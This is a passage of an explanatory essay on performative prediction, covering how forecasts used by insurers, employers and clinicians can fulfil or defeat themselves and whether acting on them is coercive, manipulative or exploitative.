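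Gottlieb and Smetters calculated insurers' gains and losses on all 56 policies on sale in California in February 2013 that would pay $500,000 if a healthy 35-year-old man died within 20 years. The insurer would gain between $177 and $1,486 in present value if he dropped the policy between the fifth and tenth years, but lose between $304 and $2,464 if he kept it for the full term. In 2006, an insurance executive presented a similar calculation to other actuaries for a typical lifelong policy. The profit margin was 13.6 percent if 4 percent of customers let the policy lapse each year, and −12.8 percent if none did.

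Unlike Allstate, a life insurer needs to forecast only how many customers will lapse, not which ones, and it charges the same price to those who will and those who won't. Customers are much worse than the company at predicting lapses. Gottlieb and Smetters surveyed people who had bought policies from TIAA-CREF, a large insurer, in the previous two years. Only 2.8 percent planned to stop early, but the company's records suggested that about 60 percent would.

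Competition leads insurers to pass the gains from this on as lower premiums, so they do not make unusual profits. The customers whose lapsed policies fund those lower premiums are often less well off. Smaller policies, which poorer households tend to buy, lapse more often. *Poverty Tax* (Mendelson 2024), a summary of research at Columbia Business School, reports that poorer households are also more likely to let their policies lapse during recessions.

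Depending on lapses is also risky for the insurer. Conseco raised premiums for many customers, in some cases tripling them, and told a bankruptcy court that fewer people than expected had lapsed. The court ruled that its contracts did not allow increases for that reason. Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald (2024) point out in *Lapse-Supported Life Insurance and Adverse Selection* that if the people most likely to die are also the least likely to lapse, as someone with a worrying genetic test result might be, the insurer keeps its most expensive customers at a price that assumed many would leave. The insurer could avoid this by designing policies that make no surplus from lapses, or by sharing any surplus with policyholders afterwards instead of cutting premiums in advance.

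### Does a higher price or a harder exit keep people in place?

Raising the price makes a forecast that a customer will stay less likely to come true, because it gives the customer a reason to leave. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* notes that a high renewal offer can increase departures in later years as well. The British evidence is consistent with this. After Britain banned price walking, long-standing customers left less often than before, and customers in their first few years left somewhat more often. Price walking works for an insurer only because most of the customers it targets stay despite the increase.

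Making it harder to leave can make customers look more loyal than they are. In home insurance, between 20 and 22 percent of customers with automatic renewal left each year, compared with 32 to 39 percent of those without it. Some of this gap must exist because customers who mean to shop around are more likely to turn automatic renewal off. But if a firm accepts cancellations only by phone, some customers will stay because leaving is a nuisance. The firm's records will then show them as loyal, and the next model trained on them will forecast that similar customers will stay.

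Gottlieb and Smetters argue that life insurance pricing itself causes some of the lapses that insurers expect. They say high early premiums leave a household with less money to spare, so the family is more likely to drop the policy if someone loses a job. Economists have more often assumed that people who have paid a lot in advance will keep what they have bought. *Sunk Costs and Screening* supports this older view. It found that customers who paid more at the start by backdating their policies were less likely to lapse, partly because they were more committed to begin with and partly because they had already spent the money.

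Most lapses may not depend on the early premiums. The published version of *Lapse-based insurance* (Gottlieb and Smetters, 2021) attributes 37.8 percent of recent lapses to people forgetting to pay, and only 15.4 percent to an unexpected need for money. *Why do life insurance policyholders lapse?* (2021) estimates that a large share come from individual circumstances unrelated to health, income or the wish to leave money to heirs, which could include forgetting. An insurer could probably prevent some of these lapses with better reminders, but it would expect to lose money on each customer it kept this way.

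## When acting on a forecast makes it come true

A forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. Insurers that make it hard to cancel can help their own forecasts of loyalty come true, and managers who neglect an employee because she might quit can drive her out. A forecast is self-defeating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely, as when a pay rise persuades the employee to stay. Accuracy figures can't show which has happened, and they can even improve when a forecast does harm. The most reliable way to find out is to take no action on the forecasts for a randomly chosen group and compare its outcomes with everyone else's.

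### A false rumour about a bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining it as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He illustrated it with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right, a result Merton called a "reign of error".

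Merton's main real-world example was race in the United States. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of black workers then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. As evidence that exclusion was the cause, Merton pointed out that black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit black workers. Those industries may have differed in other ways, but he was right to compare places where people acted on the belief with places where they had stopped. In a footnote he also named the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which prevents itself from coming true.

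Merton's definition requires the belief to be false to begin with, which makes it too narrow for most forecasts of life decisions. A 10 percent chance of quitting may be exactly right for employees whom nobody treats differently. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids the problem by asking what would have happened if the belief had been different. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and gives him harder work, and he does well. The belief was self-fulfilling only if he would have done worse with a teacher who thought him mediocre. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misread what happened and assume the pupil was gifted all along.

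Biggs also doubts that beliefs always cause the actions attributed to them. He suspects that white Americans' belief in black inferiority was often an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting the belief would have changed little. Similarly, a manager who already wanted to be rid of an employee may cite a high flight-risk score that had no influence on the decision.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

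In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a reply to this argument in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished a private forecast, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one, and asked whether a public forecast could still come true after people had reacted to it.

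Suppose a company announces that a share ŷ of its staff will leave next year, and a share R(ŷ) leaves once the staff have heard the forecast. The forecast is right if ŷ = R(ŷ). On a graph of R(ŷ) against ŷ, the right forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. Both shares must be between 0 and 1, so the line for R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the line has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point will come true even though everyone has heard it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in 1954.

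This proves only that a right forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never know that much. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of an economy and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

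A public forecast can also come true with disastrous results. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When nearly everyone is a tracker and believes a forecast, publishing it can make it come true even if it would have been wrong had it stayed private. Merton's rumour is an example.

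### A company that retrains its model every year

The 1954 argument concerned one central forecast for everyone. Organisations now make a separate forecast for each person, and they update the model as new data comes in. In a simplified example, 10 percent of a company's staff leave each year as long as nobody uses scores. The company then gives managers a score s for each employee, and they stop training people with high scores, so that an employee's chance of leaving becomes

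0.10 + 0.5s

All the employees are alike, so the model gives everyone the same score, the share who left the year before. The table also shows a second company, where managers respond to high scores by helping people, so the chance of leaving is 0.10 − 0.5s.

| Year | Score where managers stop training | Share who leave | Score where managers help | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
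| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 7.5% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 19.4% | 6.25% | 6.9% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Both models end up perfectly calibrated, even though using the scores has doubled departures at the first company and cut them by a third at the second. The first company forecasts that 20 percent will leave, and 20 percent do, so an analyst who saw only this year's scores and departures would find nothing wrong.

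Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. (Juan Perdomo also led the later study of Wisconsin's school scores.) The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which do something rather than report something, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain. In the theory, θ stands for the settings of a model, which in the example is just the score. D(θ) is the distribution of the data that results from using that model, in the example the mix of people who leave and stay. The error that a model makes on one person's record z is ℓ(z; θ), for instance the squared gap between the score and what happened. A model's performative risk is its average error on the people it has itself influenced:

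PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining means choosing the next model θₜ₊₁ to have the smallest average error on the data that resulted from using the current model θₜ. A model is stable if retraining gives the same model back, as happens with the 20 percent score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the company sees no data that contradicts its model.

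Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution moves when the model changes by one unit. In the example, raising the score by one point changes the share who leave by half a point, so ε is 0.5. γ is the error's minimum upward curvature around its lowest point, and a larger γ makes the best model easier to pin down. β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes a little. For squared error both equal 2, so γ/β is 1 and the condition holds. Each year, the gap between the current score and the stable one shrinks to at most εβ/γ of its previous size, here one half, as the table shows.

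If the response is stronger, the scores may never settle. Suppose 20 percent of employees would leave without scores, and managers' help reduces the chance that an employee with score s leaves to 0.20 − s. In the first year the model gives everyone 20 percent, managers help, and nobody leaves. The next model therefore gives everyone 0 percent, managers stop helping, and 20 percent leave. The scores will alternate between 20 and 0 percent for as long as the company retrains this way, and each new model will be wrong for the year in which managers use it.

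The researchers also simulated a lender that retrained its model while applicants changed facts such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but not when they could change a lot. Adjusting the model in small steps also led it to settle when applicants responded weakly. None of the simulated settings met the theoretical condition for this second method, so the condition may be stricter than a real lender would need. The simulation used 18,357 real applicant records, but the researchers chose how the applicants would respond.

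### The stable model and the most accurate one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model would have produced different data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. In the example, the formula for leaving gives the average squared error of a score. The table adds a third, high-turnover company, where 40 percent of employees leave when there are no scores and managers again stop training people with high scores.

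| Chance of leaving | Model | Score | Share who leave | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 + 0.5s | Stable | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0.10 + 0.5s | Optimal | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.10 − 0.5s | Stable | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.062 |
| 0.10 − 0.5s | Optimal | 17.5% | 1.25% | 0.039 |
| 0.40 + 0.5s | Stable | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.40 + 0.5s | Optimal | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

None of the optimal scores is calibrated. At the first company, the optimal model predicts a 0 percent risk of leaving for everyone, which is false but stops managers from withdrawing training. At the second, it overstates the risk so that people get more help. Fewer people leave in both cases, but only because outcomes are easy to predict when they are the same for nearly everyone. At the third company, the easiest outcome to bring about is that nearly everyone leaves, so the model with the lowest error predicts that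 everyone is certain to leave, and 90 percent do.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore say a model can predict well by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world towards something easier to predict. The first company's second year shows the difference. Its old score of 10 percent had an average squared error of 0.130. On the same data, the new score of 15 percent would have had an error of 0.1275, so the analysts would reasonably adopt it. But once managers act on the new score, more people leave and the error rises to 0.145. Each retraining improves the fit to last year's data but leaves the company with a less accurate model than before.

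Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly to the model. When people respond strongly, a company will find the stable model much easier to reach. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a company can check that a model is stable using only data from that model, but to show that a model is optimal, it would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

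### When harm makes a model look better

The model's ranking of employees can also improve because acting on it harms some of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, nobody acted on the flags, and 60 of the 200 flagged employees quit, along with 40 of the other 800. Suppose instead that 100 of the flagged employees quit because managers stop training them, or that only 30 quit because managers help them. In both cases, 40 of the other 800 still quit.

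| | Nobody acts | Managers stop training | Managers help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged employees who quit | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| All employees who quit | 100 | 140 | 70 |
| Precision | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Recall | 60% | 71% | 43% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The model and its flags are the same in all three columns. The model appears most accurate where managers drove 40 people out and least accurate where they persuaded 30 to stay. A company that audits its model by checking whether flagged employees quit would keep the harmful system and might scrap the useful one.

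Calibration misleads in a similar way. If flagged employees had a calibrated 30 percent risk of quitting before anyone acted, and 30 percent still quit after managers start acting, the old scores remain calibrated. But the managers' efforts have then made no difference on average, unless some other change cancelled out their effect. A company whose actions work should expect its old scores to become too high. Retraining will make the scores calibrated again, but it will also remove this evidence that the actions worked.

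*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital forecast. A high predicted risk of readmission can lead staff to follow up with a patient after discharge, which may prevent the readmission. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If the follow-up works, the first forecast looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records. The second looks correct even if the patient would have survived with treatment.

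### Cut-offs and other jumps

The condition for retraining to settle does not allow jumps, and organisations often create them by acting only on people whose scores pass a cut-off, as Wisconsin did with its labels for pupils. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case, which fits an imaginary company that scores employees on their chance of leaving. Everyone with a score of 50 percent or more gets help and stays, and everyone below 50 percent leaves. If the model gives everyone 100 percent, nobody leaves. The retrained model then gives everyone 0 percent, and everybody leaves. No single score is right, so the company alternates between the two outcomes.

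*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a calibrated forecast is always possible, however abruptly people respond to it, when a person's score changes their outcome but not the recorded facts about them (outcome performativity). This condition holds for a pupil whose score prompts a counsellor to help, but not for a loan applicant who closes a credit card to improve his score.

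The solution is to let the forecaster choose among scores at random. At the imaginary company, half the staff would get 50 percent and the other half a tiny fraction less. The first half would stay and the second half would leave, so about 50 percent would leave in all, as forecast. To find such scores without knowing how people respond, the forecaster can use an algorithm that sets one person's score at a time:

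1. For each possible score, it adds up the past errors (the outcome minus the score), giving more weight to people with similar facts and similar scores.
2. If the total is positive even at a score of 100 percent, past scores were too low and it predicts 100 percent. If the total is negative even at 0 percent, it predicts 0 percent.
3. Otherwise it picks a score at which past errors cancel out.
4. It observes what the person does and moves on to the next.

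The final forecaster picks one of the algorithm's earlier versions at random for each new person. Its calibration error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people observed, so observing four times as many people about halves the error. The error falls about as fast for forecasts that influence nobody.

These forecasts are correct on average, but they may be worthless. Perdomo gives an example in which a person's chance of doing something is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is calibrated, but everyone gets nearly the same forecast and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0 percent for everyone would reduce the error to 0.01, because only 1 percent would then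 do it. Forecasting 100 percent for everyone would reduce it just as much, because 99 percent would do it. If the forecast is about quitting, these two forecasts are equally accurate, though almost nobody leaves the company in the first case and almost everybody leaves in the second. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can aim for a better outcome instead of accuracy, but then someone has to decide which outcome is better.

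### How much the theory assumes about people's responses

Real employers and clinics may not know how people respond to their scores, and the response may not be smooth. This is most serious for Grunberg and Modigliani, whose forecaster has to know the response in full. Retraining requires much less knowledge. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the company generally does not know D(θ) and simply collects new data each time. They do need the response to be weak and free of jumps. A company can't check this in advance, but it can watch whether its scores settle. The 2025 method also works with jumps, but it gives identical people different scores at random.

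The original theory also makes an assumption that is harder to defend, that using the same model twice always produces the same data, whatever happened in between. But an employee who misses two years of training doesn't get them back when her score falls. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) allows the data to depend on earlier data as well, though it still rules out jumps. The paper uses German labour-market records to study job centres that offer training to people forecast to be at high risk of long-term unemployment. The more people a centre assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee that a model fitted to its records will work for job seekers elsewhere. An organisation that acts on more of its forecasts therefore learns less about what would have happened without them.

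The formula 0.10 + 0.5s is also invented, and neither HP nor IBM has published a measured response that could replace it. The example shows that a calibrated model can be harmful, but it doesn't show that any employer's model is harmful.

The strength of the response also depends on who makes the forecast. A navigation app's forecast of a quick route could cause a traffic jam if half of all drivers use the app, but not if only one in a thousand does. Researchers use the term "performative power" for a firm's ability to steer people through its predictions, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that measuring it could help antitrust investigators. The 0.5 in the employee example plays a similar role. It would be smaller if staff could easily get the same training elsewhere, because their manager's neglect would then matter less.

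### Testing a forecast with a comparison group

To find out whether a particular forecast fulfils or defeats itself, an investigator can ask:

1. Who sees the score? The person it concerns may react to it even if nobody else acts, as a patient might to a warning that she is likely to drink.
2. What do those people do differently because of it?
3. Does that raise or lower the chance of the predicted outcome?
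4. Did someone leave a randomly chosen group alone, so that the answer to the third question rests on more than a guess?

The theory of performative prediction compares models with one another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory never considers the case in which nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, agree that people should judge a model by its effects, but say that once an organisation is using a model, it can't observe what would have happened without it. They recommend comparing the model with the organisation's current practice instead.

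An organisation can keep its current practice for a random share of people and observe that group directly. Biggs considers experiments the strongest proof that a belief has fulfilled itself. In the best-known design, researchers pick pupils at random, tell their teachers that these pupils have great potential, and compare their results with those of their classmates at the end of the year.

A manager who knows the scores of half her team may treat the whole team differently, so it is safer to compare whole teams or stores, assigned at random, as the researchers did in the spa chain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the quit rate from 10 to 12 percent, a company would need about 3,800 people in each group, and more if it randomised whole teams.

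| Case | Who sees the forecast | What they do | Effect on the outcome | Random group left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard | A few senior managers | Not reported in detail | Quits fell in one team, cause unknown | No |
| NarxCare | Doctors and pharmacists | May refuse opioids | Unknown | No |
| First phone company | The company | Calls to suggest a new plan | 10.0% left instead of 6.4% | Yes |
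| Second phone company | The company | Calls to likely leavers | 1.9 points fewer left | Yes |

Other things could explain the fall in turnover at Hewlett-Packard, and even if acting on the forecasts caused it, the effect might not have lasted. If managers persuaded flagged employees to stay and HP then retrained the model, the new data would show that people like them rarely leave. Their scores would fall, managers might relax, and the resignations could return.

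It is unclear whether refusing opioids because of a patient's NarxCare score makes the patient safer. The patient may take fewer pills, or may buy drugs elsewhere and be in more danger. The refusal could also raise the score without any change in danger, since the score reflects how many prescribers a patient has used and another doctor may then prescribe. Later clinicians might take the higher score as confirmation that the first doctor was right. Researchers could measure these effects by hiding the score from a random group of clinicians.

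The phone trials show whether the calls made customers more or less likely to leave, which neither company could have learned from the customers it called alone. The first company would have seen 10.0 percent of its overspenders leave and concluded that overspending is a strong warning sign. The second would have seen fewer people leave than its model forecast and might have thought the model too pessimistic. But neither company called customers picked without a forecast, so the trials can't show whether the forecast made the calls more or less effective.

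## When acting on a forecast is coercive

Managers who stop training employees who are forecast to quit may drive some of them out, but harming people is not the same as coercing them. Philosophers mostly use "coercion" to mean using a threat to make someone do something or not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes mere disapproval and emotional manipulation from the term. In this sense, organisations rarely coerce people when they act on forecasts, because they seldom tell the people affected, and nobody can give in to a threat they haven't heard. They come closest when they attach a penalty to refusing something and the person can't bear that penalty. A secret penalty can be just as wrong as coercion, but for other reasons.

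### Threats, warnings and offers

Most modern discussion starts from *Coercion* (1969), an essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Mitchell Berman, a legal theorist, gives the basic form of the proposals at issue as "Unless you x, I will y." A set of university lecture notes, also called *Coercion* (2026), goes through Nozick's conditions one at a time. Suppose a manager tells an employee that he will cancel her training if she applies for jobs elsewhere. He coerces her into not applying if:

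1. He threatens to cancel the training if she applies, and knows he is threatening this.
2. Losing the training would make applying a much worse option for her.
3. Part of his reason for deciding to cancel it is to make applying worse for her.
4. She does not apply.
5. Part of her reason is to avoid losing the training.
6. She knows that he has threatened her.
7. Applying and losing the training would leave her worse off than not applying.

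The manager's reason matters because it separates a threat from a warning. A teacher who tells a lazy pupil that he is going to fail is not threatening him if she would fail him anyway. The Wisconsin group's morning messages about the risk of drinking are also warnings, because nobody will cause a lapse if the reader ignores them.

An offer can also have a condition, such as a bonus for staying another year. Nozick distinguishes offers from threats by whether they make the result of a choice better or worse, respectively, than it would normally be. Philosophers call the normal course of events the baseline, and much of their disagreement is about how to choose it.

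### The baseline

Suppose a driver paid $1,000 for car insurance last year. One insurer keeps the price at $1,000 and takes off $100 if she lets a phone app record her driving. Another raises the price to $1,100 and gives the same discount on the same condition. Refusing the app costs her $100 either way, but if last year's price is the baseline, the first insurer is making an offer and the second is making a threat. If the second insurer's costs have risen by a tenth, the normal price is now $1,100 and its proposal is also an offer. The driver sees only the prices, so she can't tell whether the second proposal is an offer or a threat.

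"Normal" can also mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats his slave every day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating the slave or owning him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

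The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the expected course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. Another handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), explains that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which roughly means asking how the person would have fared without the proposer's involvement. Taken alone, this baseline would excuse too much, because a pharmacist who must by law supply a medicine for free but demands $50 for it also leaves the patient no worse off than if there were no pharmacist.

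The pharmacist's demand is a threat because the patient already has a right to the medicine. Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), which Berman calls the most comprehensive account, defines a proposal as coercive if it both leaves someone no reasonable choice but to accept and would, if accepted, leave them worse off than they have a right to be in relation to the person who makes it. *Legal and Extra Legal Voluntariness* draws a similar test from the law on contracts signed under duress, and stresses that its two parts are independent. Strong pressure isn't always wrong. For example, a surgeon who offers the only cure for a fatal disease leaves the patient no reasonable choice, but does nothing wrong by charging a fair fee.

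The drawback is that people have to agree on what an organisation owes someone before they can agree on whether it has coerced them. If two people disagree about whether a company owes its staff training, calling its conduct coercive will not settle the argument.

### Five uses of a forecast

To show that an organisation coerces someone by acting on a forecast, a critic needs three premises:

1. The organisation ties a cost to a choice the person can make, and the person knows it.
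2. The cost leaves the person with less than the organisation owes them.
3. The person has no acceptable alternative to giving in.

| Use of the forecast | Known cost tied to a choice? | Less than the person has a right to? | No acceptable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus offered to a likely leaver | No, a benefit | No | No, she can refuse |
| Training quietly withheld from a likely leaver | No | Depends on her contract and company policy | Depends on other employers |
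| Higher premium for a customer unlikely to switch | Yes, she must pay or lose the policy | Only if a law or promise limits the price | Rarely, since others sell cover |
| Treatment refused over a relapse score | Not if the refusal is final | Yes, if the score is the only reason | Often |
| Discount for sharing phone data | Yes, she loses the discount | Depends on the price without it | Depends on her income and other insurers |

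An employee who refuses a retention bonus is in the same position as before. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that, on theories that tie coercion to threats, even a job offer can't coerce the person who receives it, although some philosophers defend the idea of a coercive offer. But the repayment terms can add a threat. If the company pays her $5,000 and wants $5,000 back if she leaves early, accepting has cost her nothing. If it wants $15,000 back, it is threatening her with a $10,000 loss for leaving, though she agreed to this in advance.

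An insurer that raises a loyal customer's premium resembles Frankfurt's merchant, and the customer can usually buy insurance elsewhere. She has a stronger complaint where the law requires prices to be based on costs, as Maryland's regulator held when it rejected Allstate's plan. The forecast also makes the third premise more likely to hold, because some customers who seem unlikely to switch are unable to. An accurate forecast will help the insurer find them, even if nobody at the company knows why they stay.

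A doctor who refuses treatment outright because of a relapse score is not trying to make the patient do anything. If he says he will treat her only if she takes a monthly drug test, he is making a proposal, and whether it is a threat depends on what he owes her. He owes her a judgement about her own condition, but not a drug that he has good medical reasons to think will harm her, and the test may be a sensible precaution. If his only reason is a score drawn from other people's records, his proposal is close to that of the pharmacist who demands $50. She may have few alternatives, especially if other doctors see the same score, as many do with NarxCare.

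The discount for phone data is the hardest of the five to judge, because it depends on how much refusing costs and who pays. In 2017, a US court faced almost the same question about medical information.

### What it costs to refuse a health programme

US law generally forbids employers to require medical examinations, or to ask staff about disabilities, unless the job makes it necessary. The Americans with Disabilities Act makes an exception for employee health programmes if taking part is "voluntary", and a law on genetic information has a similar exception. Neither law defines the word. For years the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which administers both, held that employers could not reward staff for disclosing this information. In 2016 it began allowing a reward or penalty of up to 30 percent of the cost of one employee's health insurance, and AARP, which represents older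 Americans, sued the agency over the change.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017), Judge John Bates noted that "voluntary" can mean either free from coercion or without payment. The EEOC had chosen the first meaning, which he accepted. He also thought the agency better placed than a court to decide when a payment becomes coercive, because voluntariness is "a matter of degree". But he found that it had not considered anything relevant to that question, and he rejected each of its three reasons for choosing 30 percent:

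- It wanted to match the limit in HIPAA, a health insurance law. HIPAA does not require participation to be voluntary, and its limit covers only programmes in which people must meet a health target, which are a minority.
- It cited "current insurance rates" but had not analysed them.
- It relied on a letter from the American Heart Association, which supported the figure but doubted that a programme with such a large incentive was entirely voluntary.

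Commenters on the rule told the EEOC that a 30 percent penalty came to about $1,800 a year, roughly two months' rent, and would double what most employees paid for insurance. The $1,800 is about 8 percent of pay for someone earning $23,000 and about 3 percent for someone earning $57,000. The judge criticised the agency for ignoring income, particularly since people with disabilities, whom the law protects, earn less on average. An employer could add a second penalty of the same size for refusing to disclose a spouse's illnesses.

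The judge ruled only that the EEOC had not explained why a 30 percent incentive isn't coercive. He initially left the rules in place because employers had designed their 2017 health plans around them. At AARP's request, the court then struck down the limit, effective 1 January 2019, according to Haynes Boone's *EEOC Wellness Regulations Vacated Beginning in 2019* (2018). The EEOC deleted the limit from its rules in December 2018 and the accompanying explanation in 2024. The National Law Review pointed out that the withdrawal left employers without guidance on how large an incentive may be.

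The rules treated a discount for taking part and a surcharge for refusing as the same, which makes sense if the question is whether the employee can afford to say no. The two differ only if the employer has changed what she would have paid without the programme. AARP accepted that some incentive could be lawful, although the member whose situation gave it the right to sue stood to lose only about 2 percent of the premium.

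The same questions apply to a driver who would rather not share phone data. A $100 discount on a $1,000 policy for sharing it through an app is unlikely to be coercive if other insurers charge about $1,000 without an app. But refusing can become expensive even if no insurer intends it. Suppose half of 1,000 drivers cost $800 a year to insure and half cost $1,200, so a single price of $1,000 covers the claims. If 400 of the cheaper drivers accept the app, the insurer can charge them $800. The remaining 600 cost about $1,133 each on average, so the 100 cheaper drivers who value their privacy now pay about $333 more than their claims cost. The insurer hasn't threatened these drivers, but refusing costs them more because other drivers accepted the app.

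### A penalty nobody announces

Nozick gives the example of someone who does not know that he will be caught and punished if he robs a bank. He is not free to rob it, but nobody has coerced him. An employee whose manager quietly stops training her because she seems likely to leave is in a similar position. She doesn't know why she is losing the training, so she can't decide to stay in order to keep it. The manager probably isn't trying to change her mind either. He just doesn't want to spend money on someone he expects to leave.

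Announcing the penalty would not always give her a condition she can meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* contrasts threats that aim to motivate someone with statements such as "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you", which are conditional but give the listener nothing to do. A penalty for a high score is similar if the score depends mainly on her age or how far she lives from the office, which she can't reasonably change.

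Withholding training is wrong because the manager punishes her for something she has not done and gives her no chance to respond. He also breaks a promise if her contract or the company's policy entitles her to the training, and deceives her if he blames the budget. She may plan her career around prospects she no longer has, and the more performative power the company has, the more this is likely to harm her. The US case against CompuCredit, a lender that cut some customers' credit after they paid for marriage counselling, was also about deception rather than coercion.

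A secret penalty can turn into a threat if word gets out. Suppose employees start to believe that anyone who updates a public CV loses training, so they stop updating theirs. If managers learn of this belief and encourage it to keep people from leaving, they are using a threat, even though they have never announced one.

### Manipulation and exploitation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. A coerced person understands her options and can see that only one is acceptable, whereas a manipulated person does not understand how someone is influencing her. One of the paper's examples is Uber, which showed drivers maps that mixed actual with predicted demand. Drivers who tried to log off might see a message that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings total. *Technology, autonomy, and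 manipulation* (2019), by the same researchers, adds that online manipulation targets weaknesses in how people make decisions. A forecast of which drivers respond to messages like Uber's would help a company find those weaknesses.

Quietly withholding training is not manipulation, because the manager isn't steering the employee towards any decision. The friendly talks in the Chinese spa chain come closer to manipulation. They were meant to reduce quits, and nobody told the unhappy workers why they were chosen for one, so the talks seem to count as hidden influence. That may show the definition of manipulation as hidden influence is too broad, since few people explain their reasons for being kind. But Wu and Liu's survey suggests that workers care whether the kindness is genuine.

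Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it doesn't require threats or secrecy. Even if an insurer told everyone that it charges loyal customers more, a seriously ill customer would still have no time to look for another policy. She may be better off with the expensive policy than with none. Most price increases based on forecasts that a customer will stay are therefore better described as exploitation than as coercion.

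### Judging one person by what others did

Some people object even to harmless forecasts, because a forecast judges someone by what similar people did. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 percent of young offenders from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of doing so. In his view that offender is certain either to reoffend or not to, and the causes are in his own life. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets this beside a reply by the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who asked how a doctor can learn anything from earlier patients if every patient is unique.

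Hill's reply convincingly answers the claim that nobody should infer anything from other people's cases. A manager who thinks a restless employee will leave is also relying on memories of restless employees who left. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, including statistics. By that standard, a manager would be wrong to look only at a flight-risk score or to ignore a reliable one.

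Another philosopher, Benjamin Eidelson, ties treating people as individuals to autonomy. He thinks it means giving weight to how they have shaped their own lives and respecting their capacity to make their own choices. This better explains what is wrong with withholding training from an employee who is likely to leave, because the manager acts as if the employee had already decided to go. It is a weaker objection to offering her a talk or a bonus, which leaves the decision to her.

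### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to "predictive optimization", which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Flight-risk scores qualify if managers act on them. Wisconsin's choice of which schools to support would not, because it would concern schools rather than individual pupils.

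The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then studied eight with serious consequences, including tools for assessing job applicants, borrowers, students at risk of dropping out and people applying for life insurance. They checked each one for seven flaws:

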